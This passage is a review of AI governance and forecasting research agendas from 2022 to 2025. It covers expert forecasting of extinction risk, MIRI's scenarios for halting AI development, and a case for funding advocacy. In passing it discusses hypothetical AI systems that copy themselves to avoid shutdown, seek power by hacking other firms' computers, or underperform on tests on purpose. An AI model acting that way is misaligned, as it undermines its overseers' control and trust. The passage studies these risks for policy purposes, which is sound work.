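| Subject | Karnofsky, 2022 | Stein-Perlman's selection, 2023 | Finnveden's memo, 2023 |
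|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of alignment | First on the list | Nothing directly on it | Left out on purpose |
| Takeoff | Its speed, and early uses of AI | Davidson's report on its speed | How governments could keep up |
| Medium-run goals | Yes | Rethink Priorities' survey | No |
| What AI companies should do | When close to transformative AI | GovAI's survey and the paper on testing | How to treat AI systems that may matter morally |
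| Checking that companies follow rules | Only in passing | The papers on testing and chips | No |
| What a good outcome looks like | Yes | No | Yes |

All three include something on how companies should behave and on how quickly AI might change the world. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the same people and institutions weren't involved in more than one of them. Open Philanthropy employed Karnofsky and Davidson and paid for Rethink Priorities' survey. Karnofsky and Muehlhauser are among the named respondents to GovAI's survey.

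The clearest change from 2022 to 2023 is from asking what the future will be like to asking what companies and governments should do now. By May 2023 the White House had summoned the heads of the leading AI companies, the European Union was arguing over how its AI Act should treat general-purpose systems, and Britain was drafting its own rules. For a government in that position, a list of practices is more immediately useful than a report on the value of possible futures. In June, Karnofsky made the same shift by publishing a playbook for reducing AI risk. Stein-Perlman recommended it, but hesitated to call it research because so little of it was new.

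People still disagreed about who should act. After OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive in November 2023 and he returned within days, johnswentworth could no longer see how a company's own rules would stop it from releasing a dangerous model, so he put laws far ahead of company practices. A commenter replied that company practices affect the law too. When a court decides whether a developer was negligent, it may ask what a reasonable developer would have done, and the industry's best practices are evidence of that. If so, one careful company could increase the legal risk for careless ones, and GovAI's list would be useful even if most companies ignored it.

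For many of the highest-scoring practices, it made sense to stop asking how hard alignment would be. Testing a model for dangerous capabilities, for example, is a good idea whether alignment is easy or hard. The answer matters much more for a practice like not releasing models far more capable than any existing one. If alignment is hard, this could prevent a catastrophe, but if it is easy, the company gives up its lead and the public goes without a useful product for little benefit. Respondents gave that practice the second-lowest score of the 50, and more of them disagreed with it than with any other.

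## Turning disagreements into questions that can be forecast, 2023–2024

Nobody could settle by argument how hard alignment would be, and well-informed people disagreed widely about the overall risk from AI. In spring 2023, one group of them typically put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at about one in a thousand, and another at one in four. Many smaller events will happen before 2100, and people can say in advance how each would change their estimate. Karnofsky had hoped for an experiment that optimists and pessimists would both accept as a test, and forecasters looked for events that could serve the same purpose.

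### How much an event can teach

Suppose, as an invented example, that someone puts the risk of catastrophe at 5%. Event A has a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, this person's estimate will rise to 13%, and if it doesn't, the estimate will fall to 3%. The two possibilities average out at 5%, as they have to, because anyone who expects to end up with a higher estimate should already have raised it. The expected shift is

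20% × 8 points + 80% × 2 points = 3.2 points

Event B has only a 1% chance of happening, but it would raise the estimate to 50%. If it doesn't happen, the estimate barely changes, falling to about 4.5%. The expected shift is

1% × 45 points + 99% × 0.45 points ≈ 0.9 points

So this person would learn less on average from finding out whether B happens, although B is the more dramatic event, because less of the risk involves it. They see a 2.6% chance that A happens and a catastrophe follows (20% × 13%), just over half of the total risk. The figure for B is 0.5%, or a tenth of the total.

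The expected shift measures how much someone learns, but not whether what they learn would affect a decision. A funder that would change its plans only if the risk rose above 20% would act if B happened, but has no reason to watch for A.

### Sempere's list

In December 2023 the forecaster Nuño Sempere published *AI safety forecasting questions*, a long list that Open Philanthropy had commissioned because it wanted more accurate models of AI progress. The headings include the speed of progress, alignment, regulation, who will lead AI research, military uses, warning signs, public opinion, and mistakes that people worried about AI might make. Each question has one to three stars for importance. Most three-star questions also have a label for what somebody should do with them.

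| What to do with the question | Who might do it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Put it in a forecasting tournament | Users of the forecasting sites Metaculus or Manifold | How many operations per second per dollar will Nvidia's best chip offer in 2025? |
| Make a rough estimate from a few guessed quantities | Anyone, perhaps for a bounty | How much will the world spend on training AI in an average year up to 2040, compared with 2023? |
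| Research it | A think tank or research fellow | By 2029, will there be a better way to assess models than question-and-answer tests? |
| Gather data | Our World in Data or Epoch AI | When will AI produce most of the design work behind 15% of new US patents? |
| Forecast it anyway, though it may never resolve | A hired group of forecasters | How much risk of extinction comes from the first training run ten times the size of GPT-4's? |

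Forecasters say a question "resolves" when somebody can declare the answer. Sempere separated questions fit for a tournament from those that nobody could resolve with reasonable effort, but admitted that the boundary was "fairly arbitrary". It depends partly on how much work somebody is willing to do and partly on the site, since Metaculus asks for explicit, rigorous rules and Manifold accepts almost anything. Sempere proposed a "resolution council", a panel that would give its best judgement on questions with no official answer.

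His questions about automation show how much work this might take. To say what fraction of labour AI has automated by 2035, the council would estimate what share of the hours people worked in 2023 would no longer be needed in 2035 to produce the same things, or close substitutes. A touch screen that replaces a waiter counts, even though some customers liked the waiter. With this definition, Sempere could make Karnofsky's question about takeoff much more precise by asking how long AI will take to go from automating 15% of labour to automating 60%. He still put this question among those that may be impossible to resolve.

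Sometimes it is also unclear what forecasters should assume. For example, the chance that the first model trained with ten times GPT-4's compute will copy itself across the internet without permission depends on how much safety work and regulation there has been by then. Forecasters could assume a middling scenario, but each would imagine a different one. Averaging over every scenario is clearer but harder.

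The list gives researchers plenty to work on, including fourteen questions about what value to use for an input to Cotra's model. But the stars are only somebody's judgement of importance. Sempere included self-driving cars because, if developers can't build one that copes with all conditions by a given year, they probably can't build an agent capable of destroying the world by then either. He didn't estimate how much the arrival of such a car should change anyone's view of the risk.

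### Asking experts what would change their minds

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) is a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is the psychologist Philip Tetlock. It reports on interviews, each about an hour long, with 21 experts on AI and extreme risks and three "superforecasters", people with an excellent record on short-term questions. Interviewees first estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction, defined as reducing the population to under 5,000, by 2100. They then thought of events that had at least a 10% chance of happening by about 2030 and would raise that estimate a lot, chose the best one, and gave a new estimate assuming it had happened. They repeated this for later dates, often 2050 and 2070. The result is a conditional tree, a chain of possible events with a revised estimate at each step.

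A separate team wrote the 75 precise questions, so the interviewees didn't have to. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each, and then about 20 minutes on each question the team had selected. For comparison, they also rated ten popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold. Eleven experts each rated three or six questions.

McCaslin and colleagues didn't use the expected shift as their measure of value of information. They used a standard measure of how different two sets of probabilities are, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If someone's estimate moves from *p* to *q*, it is

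*D* = *q* log(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) log((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))

They averaged *D* over the event happening and not happening, weighted by the forecaster's own probabilities. They then divided the average by the highest value possible for that forecaster, which an oracle would provide by revealing whether extinction will happen. The score is the share of the forecaster's uncertainty that the answer is expected to remove, so somebody who starts at 0.1% can be compared with somebody who starts at 20%.

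On this measure, event A in the invented example scores about 6.8% and event B about 4.3%. The gap is smaller than before because *D* gives extra weight to large jumps. If B would raise the estimate to 90% instead of 50%, it would score about 12%, more than A, although its expected shift would still be only 1.7 points. Which event is more informative therefore depends partly on the measure.

The table gives average scores for some of the questions. The last two are popular questions from the forecasting sites.

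| Event | By | Superforecasters | Concerned experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a million people, and the response does little to prevent a repeat | 2050 | 6.3% | Not asked |
| AI systems shut many people out of voting, banking, travel, jobs or the internet | 2030 | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| Revenue from deep learning keeps doubling every two years | 2030 | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| A developer shuts down an expensive system because it seeks power | 2050 | 1.6% | 3.0% |
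| Experts think a pathogen that could end humanity will be feasible and fairly cheap to make | 2030 | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| Investment is high, alignment looks very hard, and politicians pay too little attention | 2070 | 0.5% | 10.2% |
| No AI system is both very generally capable and aligned | 2070 | 0.4% | 14.7% |
| AI passes a demanding version of the Turing test | 2030 | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| AI matches human intelligence | 2040 | 0.1% | 4.2% |

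The superforecasters rated 13 new questions and found nine of them more informative than any of the ten popular ones. Among questions that resolve in 2030, the new ones scored nine times as high on average as the popular ones, and the difference was statistically significant. A question about AI-made films, which had attracted more traders than any other AI question on Manifold, scored 0.00%. McCaslin and colleagues pointed out that this isn't surprising, because users of these sites choose questions that interest them and aren't looking for signs of extinction.

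The comparison is slightly biased towards the new questions. McCaslin and colleagues chose most of them because they did well in the quick round, but chose the existing questions for their popularity. A fairer test would also use the best of the 265 existing questions they had collected. One superforecaster also had a large effect on the result. They gave only a 0.5% chance that AI systems would shut many people out of public life by 2030, but would raise their estimate of extinction risk from 0.1% to 10% if that happened. Their answer gave the question a score of 25%, compared with an average of about 0.5% from the other seven superforecasters. Without that answer, the new 2030 questions would still be roughly six times as informative as the popular ones.

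This forecaster's answer also shows that unlikely events aren't always less informative. The forecaster gave the event a 0.5% chance and put the risk at 10% if it happened. Multiplying these gives 0.05%, which is half of the forecaster's total risk, while Event B accounted for only a tenth.

Differences between individual questions were too uncertain for the ranking to mean much. The team also could not predict what experts would find informative. To save the experts' time, five of the institute's staff and collaborators who knew the experts' views well had helped select the questions. The team then added a question drawn at random from those that had done badly in the quick round. It was about AI systems buying goods on their own, and the experts scored it second among the 2030 questions. The roughly 60 questions that the team dropped may include better ones.

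### Why the two camps disagree

The superforecasters and the experts also disagreed about what some events would mean. If no aligned general AI existed by 2070, the experts would on average become more worried, while the superforecasters would become slightly less worried, perhaps because they would take it as a sign that nobody had built general AI at all.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) describes an eight-week project in April and May 2023 in which 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, worked with 11 concerned experts to find out why they disagreed. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned expert spent 31. The median sceptic's estimate of the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned expert's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants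 said their estimates had changed for reasons other than the project's arguments.

Participants looked for cruxes, here meaning questions about events by 2030 whose answers would bring the groups' estimates closer together. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that a system could, for example, copy itself and avoid being shut down. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments but said a demonstration would move them. The concerned group would worry less if testers found nothing, because AI would have progressed for several more years without these abilities appearing. Even so, the question was expected to close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points between the median pair.

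The institute's partial explanation was that if one question could be expected to remove most of a large disagreement, people would probably disagree less already. But if two people agree completely about what an event would mean and disagree only about whether it will happen, its outcome could nearly end their dispute. The results suggest that the dispute about AI risk is mostly not of this kind, at least for events before 2030.

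Much of the disagreement seems to be about what happens later. Both groups thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people in over 95% of economically relevant mental work (the median probability was 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group). Their estimates of the chance of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years were also fairly close, at 30% and 40%. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived.

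Readers disagreed about what the lack of movement showed. One suggested that the concerned group needs longer arguments because it predicts a break with history, while sceptics can point out that nothing like this has ever happened. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that failing to persuade people with a good forecasting record is a very strong sign that this argument isn't good enough. That failure would be more convincing evidence if the record covered similar questions. Most studies of forecasting accuracy look no more than two years ahead, so being good at those questions is only weak evidence of being right about 2100.

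An adversarial collaboration can also be useful even if nobody changes their mind. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had taken part in such projects, about 34% reported a change of belief, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated. Some had learned in which conditions each side's intuition held. Similarly, given the results of the AI study, a researcher who wants to narrow the disagreement should probably study what would happen in the decades after AI overtakes people at most mental work, rather than next year's test scores. The institute published a peer-reviewed account of the study, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues' *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in 2025.

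### What a question loses when it has to resolve

Turning a worry into a question with a definite answer can change its meaning. The expert behind the question about people losing access to voting or banking had imagined AI causing significant harm and the authorities responding badly. The final version sets specific thresholds, such as AI preventing 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election, but leaves out the authorities' response. If a country met the threshold but then fixed the problem well and reassured the public, the question would still resolve as a warning sign.

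Other questions keep more of the original meaning by relying on somebody's judgement. One resolves "yes" if Carlsmith says by 2030 that he is at least 90% confident that an AI system fitting his definition of APS exists. This is easy to check, but forecasters have to predict Carlsmith's judgement as well as how AI will develop.

Even the leading crux in the disagreement study was so unclear that two people could agree to be bound by it and later disagree about whether the event had happened. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post asked whether it would count if copies of a system restarted one another after somebody switched one off, or whether the system would have to break into secure private computing clusters. The reader thought the second would take a team of human engineers.

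The same could happen with the question about developers shutting down a power-seeking system. Hacking counts as power-seeking, and the system must have cost over $5 million. Suppose a company discovers that its agent broke into another firm's computers during a test, stops it, and runs it again two weeks later with better safeguards. It's unclear whether a temporary stop counts as an attempt to disable the system, although most people would learn something from the incident either way. Sempere's resolution council could decide such cases, but forecasters would have to trust it.

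Requiring questions to resolve early also excludes some of the most useful ones. For the concerned experts, questions about 2050 and 2070 scored 5.9% on average, while those about 2030 scored 0.6%. Sempere's solution was to ask skilled forecasters about important questions even if nobody could resolve them. This produces considered opinions, but they can't be scored for accuracy.

The forecasts may be unreliable too. Respondents to McCaslin and colleagues' survey often gave answers that couldn't all be true. For instance, someone might put the total risk at 1%, but also see a 20% chance of an event after which the risk would be 10%. That path alone carries a 2% risk, more than the total. The survey flagged such answers so that people could correct them, but correcting the arithmetic doesn't show that the forecasts are reliable.

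The method also takes a lot of work. McCaslin and colleagues recommended shorter interviews that each produce only one or two questions, and suggested that language models could help write and filter questions. Models might also take over some of the rating if they can forecast as well as superforecasters. The institute claimed in July 2026 that they can, but Dominus (2026) challenged that claim in *The Copier Line*.

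### Which indicators have resolved

Some of Sempere's questions resolved quickly. He had asked when AI would first reach silver-medal standard on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. In July 2024, less than eight months after he published the list, Google DeepMind announced that its systems had done so. They took up to three days on some problems, far longer than human contestants get, but his question didn't limit how long they could take.

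An earlier tournament provides better evidence about accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 superforecasters, experts and others, and 38 of its short-term questions had resolved by mid-2025. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and that both were much more accurate than educated members of the public. But both underestimated AI progress. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters underestimated it by more, and that language models beat expectations on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*, a secondary source, reports that superforecasters had given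 the AI outcomes that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% from experts.

This counts in favour of the experts' view of AI, but sceptics could be badly wrong about a mathematics test and still keep the same estimate of extinction risk without contradicting themselves. Participants in the disagreement study had generally not found progress in AI capabilities to be a strong crux.

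Forecasts for 2025 were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found the median forecast about right on two tests, fairly close on two more, and 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills. Some forecasters had expected companies to be reluctant to report high scores on a hacking test, so they were partly predicting what companies would disclose. Any indicator that depends on published results has this problem.

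Most of the 75 conditional-tree questions have dates of 2030 or later, although some could resolve "yes" sooner. The only one with a 2026 date requires two of three things to be true: at least three review articles written entirely by AI have appeared in reasonably prominent journals, at least three apps written entirely by AI are in commercial use, and over 70% of the most-cited authors in mechanical engineering say they couldn't do their current research without AI. Checking the last of these would require a survey.

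It is therefore too early to know whether people will update as they said they would. McCaslin and colleagues suggested asking the participants again once the 2030 questions had resolved, and comparing their new estimates with the ones they had predicted. But between July 2023 and spring 2024, two of seven superforecasters had already roughly quadrupled their estimates of the risk of extinction, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%, while the other five didn't change theirs. McCaslin and colleagues thought recent events or the exercise of thinking through scenarios might have caused the increases. If estimates can move that much for reasons nobody wrote down in advance, it will be hard to tell in 2030 how much of any change came from the indicators.

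## Agendas built from scenarios, and the case for advocacy over research, 2024–2025

Governments began acting on AI before 2030, when the indicators were due to resolve. In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that assigned AI work to several federal agencies. In March 2024, the European Parliament passed the AI Act, which left many details to be decided later. Researchers could now ask about a particular law or office instead of what governments might do in principle.

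### The 2024 lists

Nathan Barnard and Erin Robertson collected questions of this kind in *AI governance and strategy* the same month. Their selection mostly reflects what Barnard thought most useful. Neither had held a job in AI governance, and Barnard had been an independent researcher for less than a year.

Some of the questions are very specific. One is whether the European bodies that write technical standards will consult technology companies by default, and another is when safety groups should have their own documents ready. A third is whether anyone could improve the Department of Homeland Security, which took on AI duties under Biden's order and is, in their account, one of the worst-rated parts of the American government. One person could answer the European questions in a few weeks by reading documents and phoning people. Questions this narrow also go out of date quickly. The Homeland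 Security question lost much of its relevance when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

GovAI also published a new list in 2024, compiled by Moritz von Knebel and Markus Anderljung. Its introduction, quoted in the forum post *list of lists of project ideas in ai safety*, offers 78 ideas because many researchers have more ideas than time. Three years earlier, Anderljung and Carlier had begun their list with American nuclear strategists in the early Cold War. According to a summary on a personal website, *AI Governance Research Ideas (2024)*, the new list includes protection for whistleblowers, ways to compare what companies invest in safety, and whether a set amount of computing should trigger regulation. It keeps a few larger questions, such as how likely governments are to nationalise AI. GovAI as a whole was moving in the same direction, and in its *Annual Report 2024* it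 planned to fit more of its work to the needs of American policymakers.

### Measuring whether rules work

Barnard's main complaint was that the field lacked causal evidence. Researchers had written many case studies of regulation in other industries, but as far as he knew, nobody had estimated the average effect of a new regulator on accident rates. He expected the United States to regulate AI mainly through standards from NIST, the federal standards agency. Barnard and Robertson thought that without statistical work, people should be extremely uncertain how useful standards are without the force of law. They admitted that good data are hard to get and natural experiments are rare.

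To study a voluntary standard, a researcher could pick an industry such as chemicals. For each firm they would need the number of accidents, the hours worked, and the date the firm adopted the standard, if it did. Comparing accidents before and after adoption isn't enough, because accidents may have been falling everywhere. A common method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change among firms that didn't adopt:

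effect = (adopters after − adopters before) − (others after − others before)

If adopters go from 10 accidents per million working hours to 6, and the other firms go from 9 to 7, the effect is −4 − (−2) = −2. That is half the effect a simple before-and-after comparison would give.

Even the −2 could be wrong. If the standard makes firms record accidents they used to ignore, it looks worse than it is. It also looks better than it is, because firms that were about to become more careful anyway are more likely to adopt it. The researcher therefore needs firms that adopted it for some reason unrelated to safety. Perhaps a government began to require the standard from suppliers with contracts over $1 million. Firms just above and just below that line should otherwise be similar. But the standard isn't really voluntary for a firm that would lose business by ignoring it, so the result might not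 apply to an AI company that would lose nothing.

The second example is liability law. Barnard and Robertson had found no good empirical work on whether changing it reduces accidents in industries like oil, where accidents are rare but large. A researcher could compare American states that changed their laws at different times, using records of spills and of how much oil each state handled. The method is the same, but there are far fewer accidents to count. If a group of states had 10 major spills in the decade before the change and 7 in the decade after, chance alone could explain the 30% fall, because a count of 10 varies by about 3 in either direction. A fall of that size would stand out clearly only if there had been roughly 75 or more spills in the first decade.

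The researcher could count small spills too, but would then have to assume that whatever prevents small accidents also prevents disasters, and people concerned about AI want to know whether it does. Laws also tend to change several things at once. In 1990 Congress greatly increased shipowners' liability for oil spills and, in the same act, required new tankers to have double hulls.

Either study would only show what happened in chemicals or oil, and someone would still have to argue that AI is similar. But if voluntary standards had done almost nothing in five industries, a campaigner would have a good reason to hold out for binding rules.

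Barnard also doubted that international agreements on AI would matter much. He wanted to know why the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals had worked so well, and how much the nuclear non-proliferation treaty had added to the protection the superpowers already offered their allies. A year later, another team put most of its hopes in an international agreement.

### Four ways the world might respond

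*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is a research agenda from the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, which Muehlhauser once ran. MIRI worked mainly on technical AI safety until 2023, when it began to move towards policy and communications.

The team assumed that AI systems will far outperform human experts, possibly within the 2020s, and that competition will push companies to let them act with less and less supervision. It also assumed that nobody knows how to inspect or reliably shape such systems' goals, and that learning how may take decades. The team expected that if developers build superintelligence (AI much better than experts at all mental work) soon, people will lose control of it and probably die out. It did not argue for this at length but referred readers to earlier work.

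The team also wanted to avoid catastrophic misuse, war between great powers, and a harmful regime that nobody can ever remove. It rated four scenarios by how likely each was to lead to these outcomes.

| Scenario | What happens | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Countries build the means to stop dangerous AI work together, and later use them | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
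| US National Project | The US government races to superintelligence and then controls AI worldwide | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | Private companies keep developing AI with little interference | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Countries keep one another's AI weak by threatening to wreck it | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The team favours the first. An *Off Switch* is the technology, law and institutions that would let governments shut down dangerous AI work worldwide. A *Halt* is the moratorium that would follow, perhaps for decades, until researchers had good reason to believe that going further was safe. The team accepted that there was too little political will for a Halt in 2025, so it mainly asked governments to build an Off Switch. People who don't expect AI to escape control might still want one because of other risks, such as terrorism. The team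 admitted that somebody could abuse an Off Switch for authoritarian ends, and hoped that a treaty binding every country equally would make this less likely.

The US National Project is a scenario drawn from accounts by the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner and by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. In it, the US government helps protect American companies from theft, restricts exports, and eventually takes charge of AI development. It then has AI systems automate AI research and uses the resulting superintelligence to gain an overwhelming advantage over every other country. The team considers this reckless but thinks a government may well try it.

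Light-Touch is roughly how things stood in 2025. Its defenders hope that protective technology will keep up with dangerous technology, but the team doubts this because biological weapons, for example, look much easier to make than to defend against. The team also expects governments to step in once AI clearly affects national security.

The Threat of Sabotage is similar to "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", an idea Dan Hendrycks and co-authors had published earlier in 2025. China and the United States might each threaten cyberattacks, or even strikes on data centres, if the other got too close to a decisive advantage. The team was unsure whether this would be stable.

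The ratings are a little unfair to the alternatives. The team gave the Off Switch low ratings assuming that countries manage to build and enforce it, and listed "difficult to implement" separately as a disadvantage, but the National Project's ratings already include the ways it could fail. A Halt that one country secretly breaks could leave the least careful developer in the lead. For example, a Halt might carry a 5% risk of catastrophe if it holds and a 60% risk if it is broken. Pursuing it would then be safer than an alternative with a 40% risk only if it had more than about a 36% chance of holding. Someone who thinks that chance is 20% could share all the team's fears about AI and still prefer another plan.

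### From a scenario to a project

The team asked what each scenario would need to work, what its main difficulties were, how to reduce them or move to a safer scenario, and how it could end well. This produced about 400 questions.

A Halt shows how a scenario narrows to a question a researcher can answer. Governments would have to monitor the chips that could train or run dangerous systems, so somebody needs to find out which chips those are. That depends on how much computing a dangerous system takes, which falls as algorithms improve. Measurements for the years after Cotra's forecast put that improvement at about threefold a year. If that rate continued after an agreement banned training runs above 10²⁵ operations, a developer could get the same result five years later with about 4 × 10²² operations, 243 times fewer. After ten years, inspectors would have to look for runs of about 2 × 10²⁰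 operations, a small fraction of what GPT-3 took.

But a Halt might also slow the improvement of algorithms, if researchers need large experiments to find better ones. How much they depend on such experiments is one of the agenda's narrower questions, and the answer could determine whether a moratorium can last ten years or only three. One person could start by finding out how much computing power researchers used to develop the most important improvements of the past decade.

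The Threat of Sabotage is stable only if

time to detect a violation + time to stop it < breakout time

where breakout time is how long a country needs to reach a forbidden capability after it starts. If a rival needs four months to notice a hidden data centre and two to disable it, a country that can finish in five months has no reason to fear the threat. The team therefore wants estimates of how long it would take to build a secret data centre, or how long China or North Korea would need to make a chip as good as Nvidia's H100. The scenario also needs security of a rather odd kind, good enough to keep terrorists out but poor enough for a rival government to see what is going on and interfere.

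| Scenario | What it needs | A question that follows |
|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Someone with the legal power to stop AI work | If the US president wanted to halt AI development tomorrow, could they? |
| US National Project | A reliable measure of America's lead | How good are Chinese models, if they might do badly on tests on purpose? |
| Light-Touch | Honest reports from companies | What would stop a company from giving outside testers a weaker model? |
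| Threat of Sabotage | Sabotage that works more than once | Will each side run out of methods as the other improves its defences? |

The team labelled questions that were too vague to be projects, and those best left to AI developers, to people inside the US government or to the future. Building a spy network to watch foreign AI projects, for example, is a job for a government. One entry, to figure out what is morally good for the universe, is labelled both "not concrete" and "future". The labels show newcomers which questions to avoid. The team also wanted to know which problems people must solve during a short pause and which can wait for a long moratorium. Just-in-time strategy, proposed in 2026, would sort the whole field by a similar test.

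Drawing questions from scenarios makes it much easier to see what an answer is for than Dafoe's map of subjects does. A lawyer who works out the president's powers knows who needs the result and in what situation. But the questions miss whatever the scenarios leave out. The team wrote mainly for the American national security community, and none of the four scenarios has China leading or a group of smaller countries setting the terms.

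### Which questions survive without the assumptions

A reader can reject the team's assumptions one at a time, with quite different results.

| If a reader thinks that | These questions lose most of their point | These still matter |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment is fairly easy | How to make a moratorium last for decades, and what would justify ending it | How to stop theft of models, and how to respond to an AI emergency |
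| Superintelligence is several decades away | Who is ahead this year, and what safety research to give to AI systems first | What past treaties achieved, and what powers governments have |
| Dangerous AI won't need many specialised chips | Where the chips are, and how to monitor them | How to control secrets, and how to keep experts away from dangerous work |
| Rival countries won't cooperate | How to design a treaty and share the benefits of AI | How long breakout takes, and how to watch rivals without their consent |

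The belief that alignment is very hard matters more for choosing a scenario than for choosing questions. Someone who expects alignment to be easy has little reason to want a decades-long Halt, but may be even more worried about terrorists stealing a model or one government using AI to dominate the rest. The team published a chart of its roughly 18 most important questions. Four are at least partly relevant to every scenario: how much computing frontier systems need, how to forecast what models can do, how to measure America's lead, and how to build a common understanding of the risks. A researcher unsure about the assumptions could sensibly start with one of the first three.

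Much more of the agenda depends on the assumption about chips. The team acknowledged that priorities would have to shift a great deal if governments couldn't control AI through computing power. Barnard and Robertson had given a reason to doubt that they could. They argued that only a few laboratories had led the field even before training became too expensive for fairly large firms, which had happened only recently, so something other than computing power must have held the rest back. They also expected chips to become less of a bottleneck in the coming years.

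Some questions matter in several scenarios but lead to opposite advice depending on the scenario. Better security at AI companies helps a National Project keep its lead and stops terrorists from stealing models. It also makes it harder for a rival to see what a company is building, which could undermine a sabotage regime and make a treaty harder to verify. The team listed whether security could be bad as a separate question. A researcher can study how to protect a model without choosing a scenario, but has to choose one to tell a government how much protection to demand.

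### Starting from what governments can't yet do

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) took a different approach that doesn't require a view on extinction. The final version came out in April 2025, a month before MIRI's agenda, and MIRI's team named the paper as one of the two earlier works most similar to their own.

In the introduction quoted in *list of lists of project ideas in ai safety*, Reuel and colleagues observed that people trying to govern AI often can't tell where to intervene or how well the options would work, and that the tools to carry out a policy often don't exist. Their example is watermarking, which puts a hidden signal into text or images to show that AI made them. Policymakers liked the idea, but it wasn't clear whether existing methods could do what they wanted, or would still work as AI improved.

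This is easy to turn into projects. For example, a computer scientist could edit or paraphrase watermarked text in many ways and count how often a detector still finds the watermark. The result would be useful to any government considering a watermarking rule, whatever it believes about superintelligence. The agenda has 31 authors, including Yoshua Bengio, Ben Garfinkel and several people who work on computing power, so it probably had to avoid depending on contested forecasts.

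The shorter-term agenda is less useful to someone choosing between policies. Better ways to check what a data centre is doing could help enforce a Halt, or help the United States deny computing power to its rivals. MIRI's team would welcome the first use and fear the second. The two agendas share many of the same tools, and a researcher could take a project from the shorter-term one and use MIRI's to see where that project might lead.

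### The argument for moving money to advocacy

In a series of seven forum posts in 2025, a campaigner who had led an American advocacy group argued that the field already had plenty of proposals and that funders should move money from AI governance research to advocacy. The campaigner wrote that about a dozen good ideas were going unused because hardly anybody was drafting them in language that legislators could approve or pressing for votes. In the campaigner's view, even the best idea needs many people to spread it, since politics is noisy and opponents push back. A few researchers can make many advocates more effective, the campaigner argued, but no discovery could replace the advocates. Yet by the campaigner's count, US AI governance had at least three researchers for every advocate.

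The posts also argued that it is often unclear who is supposed to read academic-style papers, why those readers would then act differently, and how that would make a catastrophe less likely. This criticism fairly applies the test of whether a question bears on a decision. Khan's work on chip supply chains passes that test, but a lot of published work doesn't.

The three-to-one ratio of researchers to advocates is a rough estimate. The campaigner classified organisations as research or advocacy, split their support staff in proportion, and left out government employees, most professors and full-time students. The ratio depends heavily on how one classifies people who do both. If 120 people divide into 90 researchers and 30 advocates, but 20 of the researchers spend half their time briefing officials, the ratio of full-time equivalents falls to two to one. Leaving out government staff also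 hides one way research reaches legislation, since former GovAI trainees have taken jobs in government. And the ratio doesn't show what more funding for either group would achieve. Three researchers per lobbyist might be reasonable if the lobbyist would otherwise ask for the wrong thing.

The claim that nobody was acting on the ideas was also exaggerated. Members of Congress had already introduced at least three bills on transparency, for example, and a commenter in one discussion thread concluded that there was room for a little more drafting but that the idea wasn't really orphaned.

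The campaigner attributed funders' preferences to the fact that most of them were researchers themselves. The campaigner counted about four people with academic backgrounds for every political advocate on the teams that make AI safety grants, and thought the academics might be more comfortable judging research or be friendly with researchers. A survey of staff profiles at the five largest institutional funders found nobody who had previously made grants at a mainstream foundation. The campaigner sent these funders a draft a week before publication, and several people offered corrections, but none changed the main point.

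This shows that a bias is possible, but not that it explains the grants. Open Philanthropy had long been cautious for another reason, uncertainty about whether an intervention would help or harm. The campaigner's own group had also depended on donors in this field, and the posts include a complaint that the group never learned what results those donors expected for $2 million.

As a remedy, the campaigner proposed that funders score applications against published criteria. Funders could overrule the total score but would have to explain why. The campaigner had helped run grant competitions for homelessness services, in which a rehousing programme could earn up to 8 points for providing the apartments it had promised and up to 3 for getting its clients health insurance.

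Published criteria would help applicants and make it easier to see what funders value. But a points system works best when the thing that matters can be counted, and the lack of feedback in AI governance, which the campaigner acknowledged, affects advocacy as much as research. A lobbyist can count meetings with congressional staff and edits to bills, but those numbers rise just as fast when the bill is harmful. One grantmaker quoted in *list of lists of project ideas in ai safety* had no spreadsheet for estimating how much a grant would reduce catastrophic risk, and wouldn't have trusted the results of one.

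### When is more research worth the delay?

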